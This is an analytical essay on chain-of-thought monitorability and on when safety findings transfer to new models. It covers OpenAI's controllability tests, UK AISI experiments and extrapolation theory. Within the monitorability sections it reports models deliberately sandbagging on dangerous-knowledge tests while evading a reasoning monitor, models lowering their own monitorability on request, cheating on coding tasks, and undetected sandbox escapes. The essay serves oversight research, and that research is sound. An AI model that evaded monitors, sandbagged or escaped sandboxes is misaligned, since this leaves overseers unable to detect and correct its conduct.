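Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking and three other OpenAI models. On tests that didn't require tools, they also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. They left out Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and the Claude 4 models because their developers gave outside users only summaries of the reasoning.

"Monitoring Monitorability" found most of the models it tested "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was also generally easier to monitor.

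In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of its research, OpenAI reported no material loss of monitorability in two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It warned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs could have a different effect. OpenAI also trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, and found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could often nearly match a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor. However, it trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

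OpenAI also gave a reason to expect written reasoning to be harder to monitor in later models. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations without appearing in the text.

The conference abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* describes frontier models as "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". "Frontier" here means the models the researchers tested. A developer that quoted the line about a later model would be applying the finding to that model without testing whether it still holds, even though the wording seems to cover it.

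The scoring method has also changed. In an April update, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that their original rule kept every intervention problem on which the change to the prompt seemed to have an effect. They had run each problem only 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, so many of the apparent effects were due to chance. They now use some of the runs to decide whether to keep a problem and the rest to score it.

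One of the original tests had seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training run, but after this correction too few valid problems remained to report a score for that period. OpenAI recalculated results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the new rule and added them to those models' system cards. Scores from the December paper and later cards can therefore differ even for the same model.

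### The finding that models had little control

A monitor is less trustworthy if the model can shape its written reasoning at will. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, by asking a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction, so a low score is better for monitoring.

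In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 such tasks. Scores for frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were failing to follow the instruction and then kept failing. Telling them that a monitor was reading their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

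OpenAI also found that larger models had somewhat more control, and that all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning appeared to reduce control. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk to CoT monitorability", and that "continued evaluation will be important as models advance". It said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the researchers' summary, recommends that leading developers track controllability in future models, and OpenAI promised to report it in system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards.

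OpenAI had limited this conclusion to current models, so the evidence supported it but would not have justified a claim about a model released six months later.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

In the Astra system card, OpenAI compares three of its models on the same controllability test:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
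| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures cover only chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, on three question-answering benchmarks. OpenAI compared similar lengths because short reasoning is easier to control and Astra tends to write less. The questions that lead Astra to write reasoning of this length may be harder than those that lead Sol to do so. But the increase appeared on all three benchmarks and for all eight types of instruction, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain most of it.

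The controllability figures of 15.4% in March and 60.9% in September are not directly comparable, because the March tests also included coding and tool-use benchmarks and the reported range was not limited to one length of reasoning. OpenAI states that results on the question-answering benchmarks correlate closely with those on the full set, but does not say which models it used to check this. If it checked only older models, the correlation may not hold for Astra.

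The rise began before Astra, since Sol scored more than nine times as high as GPT-5.5. A developer that looked only at the March result would have missed both increases.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Astra separately and found that it followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both rates are much higher than the ones OpenAI measured, which shows how much a controllability score depends on the test, but OpenAI also found Astra more controllable than Sol.

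UK AISI also tested how difficult a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, judging difficulty by the time a person would need. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, and Sol had the same rate on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. UK AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

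Astra was also less monitorable than Sol. With a monitor that read only the chain of thought, Astra had a lower g-mean² at most reasoning lengths, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning that often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. In two test environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. Monitors that saw everything, including the actions, also scored lower on Astra at most output lengths.

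Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. OpenAI attributes other parts to the monitor's mistakes about Sol and to one environment where Astra was worse at hiding a violation. The higher average score is therefore weak evidence that Astra's actions are more transparent in general.

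OpenAI used Sol as the monitor in these tests, whereas Guan and colleagues mostly used GPT-5 Thinking in December 2025, so scores from the two documents are not comparable. The card's comparison between the two models is sound because OpenAI used the same monitor for both. Part of the gap could still arise because Sol interprets its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's. Repeating the comparison with another developer's model as the monitor would help to check this.

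OpenAI saw a larger difference when it told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. When OpenAI gave Astra hidden maths problems that required long reasoning, a monitor with access to everything always caught it. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

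The earlier findings therefore had mixed success on Astra:

| Earlier finding | Result on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor | Held |
| Reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone | Held on average, by a smaller margin than for Sol |
| Models have less control over longer reasoning | Held |
| Models have little control over their reasoning | Did not hold |
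| Reinforcement learning reduces that control | Reversed |

Probes showed a similar pattern. Their ranking of inputs often held after an update, but their error rates changed. A developer might reasonably expect long reasoning to remain easier to monitor than short reasoning in its next model, but it has much less reason to expect a particular score. The reversed finding is a reason not to trust every trend, though it came largely from one small open model.

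### A weaker monitor affects other safety evidence

OpenAI released Astra despite the fall in monitorability, mainly because its tests indicated that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Some of those tests used monitors. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the monitor misses a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the difference in flags overstates how much Astra's behaviour improved.

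A drop in detection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The monitor would have to catch Astra's misbehaviour at less than half the rate it catches Sol's, since 34 / 73 is about 0.47, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that many of the most destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning. A smaller drop is more plausible, especially for misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake.

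OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed signs of recognising an evaluation. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check depends on the models writing such thoughts down, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put its reasoning into words. The comparison may therefore still have included some tasks in which Astra recognised the test.

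Monitorability scores are also weaker evidence if a model can change them. OpenAI asked both models to be more or less monitorable during impossible coding tasks. Sol's results barely changed, but a monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked the model to be less monitorable. A deceptive future model might be able to influence the score its developer uses to decide whether to trust its reasoning.

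### Why did the finding stop holding?

OpenAI wrote in the card that it was still investigating the increase in Astra's control. The control rose especially during reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and "quite confident" that changes in the model's architecture had not caused the increase. It found that the increase correlated with Astra's greater ability to answer without written reasoning.

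Press reports led some outsiders to suspect the architecture. The day before the release, *Red Alert*, by the AI commentator Marcus (2026), relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI was trying a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites the same outlet for the claim that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times and so can do more work before it writes a token.

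These reports are compatible with OpenAI's account. OpenAI ruled out architecture as the reason Astra can control its written reasoning, but a new architecture could still have increased how much Astra can do without writing anything.

OpenAI's later research supports this distinction. In November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model (less uncertainty about the next token) improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability.

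OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This forecast is much less reassuring than its findings from the previous December and March would have suggested. Lowering perplexity is also a basic aim of pretraining, so developers are unlikely to avoid this cause of the problem without trying to.

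Draganover argues that the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is consistent, and asks all leading developers to publish their data on it. Such data could help a developer predict, before it finishes a new model, roughly how much the model will be able to do without written reasoning. The prediction would still rest on evidence from other models, so the developer would need to test the finished model to confirm it.

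*astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup for chain-of-thought monitoring, and that within a year written reasoning will very probably be inadequate for what OpenAI now uses it for. In the card, OpenAI describes work on alternatives, including monitors that read activations, but acknowledges real uncertainty about whether they will be enough.

### Results from other developers' models

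Results from one model, Astra, can't show whether the trend extends to other companies. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on UK AISI's pre-release tests of a wider set of models. It concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". When the institute published an earlier report on the subject in May, Taylor's personal view was that oversight at the time was "pretty decent".

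凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that without writing any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take at most about 6. Both figures are higher than those in the Astra card, but the increase from earlier models to Astra is similar, at roughly seven to nine times.

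Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI limited this finding to tests with explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use.

Another experiment used a monitor that was given only the models' actions. UK AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that UK AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer.

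The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is more useful for judging its ability to escape undetected, and the 16% for judging how often it did so when asked. The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

OpenAI had found that monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while UK AISI found that such a monitor missed more escapes by recent models. The models, tasks and measures all differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show why Anthropic, for example, could not cite OpenAI's result as evidence that Claude's actions have become easier to monitor.

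### What an unchanged score can miss

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had found that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning. The graders are language models whose scores help determine the reward. If their input includes the chain of thought, training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake had probably not substantially affected monitorability.

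Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined that conclusion in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that its evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about deploying the affected models.

Part of the evidence was that g-mean² stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. The retraining experiment is therefore cross-model evidence for GPT-5.4 Thinking, while the measurements during training came from that model itself.

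Redwood's main objection is that a steady score can miss a rare but important change. Suppose a model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those runs. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning or its g-mean². The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so this would involve only 15 runs in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Redwood considered it plausible but unlikely, with perhaps a 3% chance, that the training had suppressed something like this.

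OpenAI also cited experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the reasoning did not change substantially in the ways the researchers measured. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the measured properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but weaker for rare statements about misaligned goals, because training may change different properties at different speeds.

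Evidence from one model therefore applies to another only if the two are similar in ways that matter for the claim. The experiments matched or exceeded the released models in the number of affected samples, but they did not test the property that worried Redwood most. Outsiders also couldn't judge how similar the training was overall, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret.

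Redwood points out that models can also inherit problems. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could learn to write uninformative reasoning from an older model even if no grader ever saw the new model's reasoning. Both good results and hidden flaws are more likely to carry over between closely related models.

How convincing the evidence is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood considered the final post reasonable for a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but not for one who suspects OpenAI of publishing evidence selectively.

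### How release documents used these findings

In the Astra card, OpenAI mostly reused methods from its earlier research. It applied Guan and colleagues' tests and the March controllability test to the new model, ran Sol under the same conditions, and reported that the results had got worse. It didn't cite the low scores from March as evidence that Astra lacked control. The March finding no longer described OpenAI's newest model, but the same test could still detect the change.

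OpenAI also reported the decline in a short statement for the public, *Safety overview* (2026), which lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. By contrast, Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left out the main caveats about alignment in the models' card. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises, but it doesn't specify the limit.

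This kind of reporting follows advice that researchers from several companies gave in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They warned that monitorability "may be fragile" and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

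Anthropic's August 2026 risk report addresses the broader question of whether its models could have severe misalignment that nobody has discovered. As in two earlier risk reports, Anthropic presents its experience with earlier models and its direct alignment assessment as separate claims. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The jump in controllability between Sol and Astra, which are another company's models, is an example of such a change and a reason to give the direct assessment more weight than the experience with earlier models.

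Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's finding of little harm from its own accident doesn't establish whether Anthropic's error mattered, because it concerned different models and the affected share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training was much smaller.

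The comparison leaves out Google's release documents, so it does not show whether Google has relied on similar research for Gemini. OpenAI's measurements would be weak evidence about Gemini anyway, because Guan and colleagues could not test its full reasoning and the later results show how much even successive models from one company can differ.

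## When is it justified to apply a finding to an unstudied model?

A developer can reasonably apply a finding to an unstudied model if it can say what the finding depends on and has evidence that the new model is the same in those respects. How much evidence it needs depends on the claim. It needs little to claim that a method is worth trying on the new model, but a great deal to claim that the model lacks some danger.

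### The premises of the argument

An argument from one model to another has three premises:

1. The finding holds in the source model.
2. The target model resembles the source model in certain respects.
3. The finding depends only on those respects.

If all three are true, the finding also holds in the target model.

The finding may be narrower than it looks, even in the source model. For example, a probe that seems to detect harmful requests may partly detect alarming words. Results also depend on the test conditions. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

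It is hard to assess how similar two language models are because any two are alike in some ways and different in others. Littlewood and Strigini listed obvious similarities between software products, such as a shared developer or shared tools, but knew of no convincing way to measure how much these mattered. Researchers can at least compare two language models' activations, though in Tsatsos's experiments the size of the change in activations did not reliably predict whether a probe still worked.

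The hardest part is usually knowing what a finding depends on. OpenAI did not know why the models it tested in March 2026 had so little control over their written reasoning, so nobody could list how a later model had to match them for the finding to hold. It did not hold for GPT-6 Astra.

Tsatsos called his premise the "preserved-representation assumption". It holds that a successor represents harmfulness so similarly to its base model that a linear probe from the base model still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Because he had stated this assumption explicitly, he could test it on eight successors.

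Researchers often assume that a result carries over unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise, a shortcut that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least. For example, it would be easy to justify applying a finding to a new model, because nobody has had time to find out how it differs from older ones.

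Adding caveats does not justify applying a finding to an unstudied model. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, distinguish threats, which are reasons a result might not carry over, from licensing assumptions, which are conditions under which it would. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because caveats look prudent while stated assumptions invite criticism. Anthropic named a threat when it warned that early versions of Mythos Preview might not fully represent the final one. A licensing assumption would be more specific, such as "training after this snapshot did not change how the model handles passwords", which readers could dispute and Anthropic could test.

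A finding can also stop holding because people act on it. Steel describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. The project helped everyone at first, but the faster schedule led landowners to rent harvesting machines, and poorer villagers lost their wages from field work. Earlier knowledge of the village's economy was no longer a good guide. Similarly, a developer that trains a model to lower its score on a fixed probe can destroy the relationship that made the probe useful.

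### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers may have to study the target to know that it is similar enough to the source, and by then they may no longer need the source. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, lists it as one of two basic challenges for any account of extrapolation. The other is to explain how an extrapolation can be sound even when the source and target differ in ways that affect the result.

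Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice, and it would have been unethical to feed aflatoxins to people to find out whether they respond more like rats or mice. People who had been exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too.

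Researchers made progress by comparing the species one step at a time. Mice, rats and humans all begin to break down aflatoxins in a similar way. Mice then detoxify the product very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rats, the product binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also saw in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without having to trace the whole process in a living person.

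Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the source, identify the steps where the target is most likely to differ, and compare those. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, writes the aflatoxin chain as:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is exposure to aflatoxin, Y is cancer, and E is a late step that every effect of C on Y has to pass through. If changing C still changes E in the target, no difference at X, A, Z or B has blocked the effect, so researchers do not need to check those steps separately. Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle.

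A developer could check whether a finding applies to a new language model without repeating the whole investigation. Suppose researchers find that an older model behaves better when it recognises a test. Clues in the prompt activate an internal signal for "this looks like a test", which affects later layers and, through them, the model's behaviour. Different models often have similar signals but may use them differently, so the effect on later layers is the step most worth comparing. The developer could test that step by steering the signal in the new model on a few dozen scenarios.

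Language models do not fit the method perfectly. Information in a transformer can skip layers through the residual stream, so it may bypass a component that looks like a bottleneck. As Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing*, Steel's argument also assumes that the mechanism does not push the outcome in opposite directions. The feature for risky code in Mythos Preview violated this condition because its effect could reverse as researchers amplified it further.

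Khosrowi's main criticism is that the method works less well for predictions. The aflatoxin researchers wanted to explain cancers in people who had already been exposed, whereas policymakers usually want to know what will happen when they introduce something new. If nobody in a region has ever received a free bed net, existing data cannot show whether people there will sleep under the nets or fish with them. A claim about how a new model will behave once millions of people use it is a prediction of this kind.

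But researchers can often test part of a process in advance. Khosrowi suggests trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes before handing out nets. Developers can go much further, because they can run the new model, record its activations and steer it before release. For them, the circle is mostly a problem of time and cost. It is more serious for outsiders, who usually cannot examine the new model's internals.

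### Correcting for a different mix of cases

Sometimes two models differ in a known way and a simple correction is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 95% of an older model's overt misbehaviour and 60% of its subtle misbehaviour. If 80% of the misbehaviour is overt, the monitor catches 88% overall:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

If only 40% of the new model's misbehaviour is overt, the expected figure is lower:

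0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 60% = 74%

Pearl and Bareinboim call the problem of carrying a causal result from one population to another transportability. Their formula for the simplest case is:

*P*′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*′(*z*)

The prime marks the target population, the sum runs over every value of *z*, and do(*x*) means that someone sets *x* deliberately instead of only observing it. In the monitoring example, *x* is running the monitor, *y* is catching the misbehaviour, and *z* is whether the misbehaviour is overt or subtle. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. To predict the average effect in New York, where people in the example are older, researchers would weight each age group's result by its share of New York's population.

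The correction works only if the monitor's detection rate for each kind of case is the same for both models. If the new model's subtle misbehaviour is also harder to spot, and the monitor catches only 40% of it, the overall detection rate is 62% instead of 74%.

Choosing the wrong categories can break this assumption. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had not recorded age and had instead sorted people by language skill, which varies with age but has no influence on the treatment. If both cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn language younger, no correction is needed, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error.

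The length of a model's reasoning can mislead in the same way. Short reasoning might mean that the problem was easy in one model, while in another it might mean that the model did more of the work without writing it down. When compared at the same reasoning length, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor for most lengths, so correcting for length alone would have missed part of the decline in monitorability.

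Pearl and Bareinboim show these assumptions in selection diagrams, which map causes and effects and have an extra arrow wherever the two populations might differ. Where there is no extra arrow, researchers are assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every point has an extra arrow, researchers can't learn anything about one population from an experiment in the other.

Khosrowi notes that populations can differ in their mix of cases, in how strongly one thing affects another, and in whether it has an effect at all. Reweighting corrects only for differences in the mix. In his example, extra lessons help students in one population but harm them in another, where classmates look down on those who need help. Adjusting for how many students take extra lessons would not correct a prediction that the lessons help in the second population. Further training can likewise change how strongly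 a feature affects a language model's behaviour, or reverse the effect.

The developer also has to know the mix of categories in the new model. If the categories are kinds of prompt, it can count them in ordinary traffic. If they are overt and subtle misbehaviour, it has to collect examples of the new model misbehaving. Once it has enough to estimate the mix, it can run the monitor on them and measure the detection rate directly.

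### How doubt about similarity weakens evidence

Even moderate doubt about whether two models are alike removes most of the evidence's value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers get a reassuring result from the source model. If the source is a good guide to the target, this result has a probability of 0.9 when the target is safe and 0.09 when it is unsafe. The result is then ten times as likely if the target is safe, and this ratio measures how strongly the result supports safety.

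Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the source model has no bearing on the target, and that in this case the reassuring result appears 80% of the time whether or not the target is safe. The probabilities become:

- If the target is safe: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85
- If the target is unsafe: 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.445

The ratio falls from 10 to about 1.9. Someone who initially estimated a 20% chance that the target was unsafe would lower that estimate to about 2% with a ratio of 10, but only to about 12% with a ratio of 1.9.

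| Chance that the source has no bearing on the target | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 1% | 9.3 |
| 10% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.2 |

A better study of the source model would not help much. Suppose that, whenever the source is a good guide, the reassuring result always appears if the target is safe and never appears if it is unsafe. With the same 50% doubt, the ratio would still be only 2.25.

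The calculation may also overstate the strength of the evidence, because it treats the source as equally likely to be a good guide whether or not the target is safe. Training that makes a new model unsafe could also make it unlike its predecessor. If the source has a 70% chance of being a good guide to a safe target and a 30% chance of being a good guide to an unsafe one, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

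Physicists have a similar problem with Hawking radiation, a faint glow that theory predicts black holes should emit. They have not observed it from a real black hole, so they study analogues, such as fluids that flow fast enough to trap sound. In the model presented in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016), a result from a fluid supports a claim about black holes only through an assumption that covers both, that physics at extremely high frequencies barely affects the radiation. Each new kind of analogue adds some support, but the total levels off, so even a very wide range of experiments would not be conclusive.

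*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) goes further and argues that this reasoning is circular, and that analogue experiments, though scientifically useful, cannot confirm claims about an inaccessible target no matter how many are done. The objection has less force for language models because a developer can test the target. The levelling off still matters. If ten small open models all have a certain feature, the tenth adds little to the case that a frontier model has it too, because all ten differ from the frontier model in size.

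Dardashti and colleagues also find that scientists learn less about the target from an experiment when they are already confident about the physics of the source. Similarly, a developer learns little about its new model from testing an older one if it already knew the older model would pass.

Engineers who replace safety-critical software have worked out how much this kind of doubt can cost. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system that fails on a known share *p* of the occasions when someone needs it. If an assessor has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as:

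1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

If the old system's failure rate is 0.1% and we are 99% confident that the new one is no worse, the limit on the new system's chance of failure is about 1.1%, or eleven times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the new system is worse. This is a worst case because it assumes that a worse system always fails. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) makes a similar point about old reliability data in general. Uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data, so engineers should try to estimate that effect.

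Littlewood and colleagues also show that an assessor who is certain the new system is better can still go wrong by relying on the old system's record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old system's failure rate was equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. After 100 tests without a failure, a rate of 10% is almost impossible, and the expected rate is about 0.01%. The new system is better because its rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. But a system with a 1% failure rate passes 100 tests more than a third of the time, so the new system's expected rate after passing the same tests is about 0.28%. An assessor who started from the old system's figures would underestimate this rate by a factor of 27. A developer could make the same mistake by combining a predecessor's record with a short test of its successor.

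### Some claims transfer more easily than others

The same study can be strong support for one claim about a new model and weak support for another. From easiest to hardest to transfer, the main kinds of claim are:

| Claim | What evidence from another model supports | What the developer still needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| A method can work on the new model | A good reason to try it | Try it and report how well it works |
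| A mechanism can exist in the new model | A reasonable expectation, especially if many kinds of model have the mechanism | Look for the mechanism before claiming that the new model has it |
| A rate has a given value | A rough estimate | Measure the rate |
| A danger is absent | A weak expectation | Search for the danger with a method that can find it in the new model |

Methods transfer most easily, because using a method on the new model also tests it there. Claims about mechanisms need more care. Russo notes that Steel's argument, when it succeeds, shows only that a cause has a positive effect in the target, not that it works in the same way, because different mechanisms can produce the same effect. Evidence that recognising a test improves a new model's behaviour is therefore not evidence that the model uses the same features as its predecessor.

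A rate can change even if the mechanism doesn't, because it also depends on the prompts, the threshold and the strength of each effect. A source model can sometimes give a bound instead of an exact value. For example, human cells had more aflatoxin bound to their DNA than rat cells, so Trott suggests that the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in people. But he notes that the human cells were in a laboratory and the rat cells were in living animals, which could explain part of the difference.

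A claim that a danger is absent from the new model needs the most support, because it covers every situation in which the danger could appear, and a single counterexample refutes it. It also depends on everything in the new model's training that could have created the danger, including training the source model never had. A search that finds nothing is ambiguous, because the method may not work on the new model.

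Long testing without a failure proves less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, when nothing else is known about its reliability. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running for that long again. By the same reasoning, a model that has completed 10,000 test tasks without a serious incident has about an even chance of completing another 10,000 without one, and a popular model could complete that many quickly.

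A good record with earlier products is only weak evidence that the next one is safe. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next project at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe would be 1 in 12. This calculation treats all projects as alike, and they consider such assumptions probably optimistic.

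It is easier to justify applying a finding of bad behaviour to an unstudied model than a finding of good behaviour. If an older model sometimes hid its mistakes, its developer has enough reason to look for the same behaviour in the next model, because an unnecessary search wastes relatively little effort. If the older model never hid its mistakes, skipping the search could do much more harm if the next model does hide them.

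### What would justify the step?

Shared lineage is a good reason to expect similarity, because a successor usually keeps many of its predecessor's features. It is much weaker evidence about a property that later training was meant to change. For example, a developer that has just trained a model to behave better in tests shouldn't assume that the model still produces its responses to tests in the same way as before.

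**The size of the training change** affects how strongly shared lineage supports applying a finding to a new model. Engineers often build trust in a machine by changing a proven design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this is less reassuring for software, where small differences can have large and irregular effects and a repair can introduce a new fault. It is therefore reasonable to expect average results to hold after a small update, but not to assume that no rare danger has appeared. The behavior an update trains can also matter more than how much it changes the weights.

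The stakes determine how much doubt is acceptable. Trott argues that the acceptable risk of error in any extrapolation depends on costs, benefits and values. As a rough rule, a test is worth running if it costs less than the chance that the result has changed multiplied by the cost of relying on the old result. If a test costs $20,000 and a wrong assumption would cost $10 million, the test is worth running if the chance of a change is above 0.2%. This assumes that the test would reveal the change and that the developer would act on it.

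A bridging test can restore much of the evidence's value. In the earlier example, the source had a 50% chance of being a good guide to the target. Suppose the developer runs a small comparison that the target would pass 95% of the time if the source is a good guide and 20% of the time if it isn't. A pass raises the chance that the source is a good guide to about 83%, and the ratio from 1.9 to about 4.1.

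The test on the new model has to be large enough to support the claim. If a monitor still catches 95% of misbehaviour, it would miss two or three of 50 labelled examples. If its catch rate has fallen to 70%, it would miss about 15, so even this small test would probably reveal the drop. Ruling out a danger that appears once in 10,000 tasks with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tasks without an incident.

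A developer can rely on results from another model, without testing whether they hold for the new one, when choosing a method, following up a warning or making a low-stakes claim about a lightly updated successor. If a safeguard depends on a probe or a detection rate, the developer should test the probe or measure the rate on the new model. If the developer claims that a danger is absent, it should look for that danger directly in the new model and treat results from older models as background.

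### Objections

Someone might object that every test requires extrapolation, since even a test of the released model covers only a sample of prompts, and users will write others. Dardashti and colleagues make the same point about ordinary experiments. To learn how well iron conducts heat in the Earth's core, researchers heated and compressed small samples in a laboratory, but they still had to argue that the samples behaved like the core.

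This is a good reason to be modest about every test, but some tests still provide better evidence than others. Evidence from another model has to carry over twice, from the source to the target and from test prompts to real use. A reader who is 90% confident in each step should be 81% confident in both, if the steps are independent. Testing the target removes the first step. The iron researchers also matched the material, pressure and temperature to those in the core. A developer that tests the released model has matched the model and mainly needs to worry about the prompts.

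Retesting can be fast enough even when companies release models in quick succession. Anthropic repeated its inhibition experiment for Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card. Refitting a probe can be quick too, since Alpman and Altun estimated that a probe refitted on fewer than 60 labelled examples would match a translated one.

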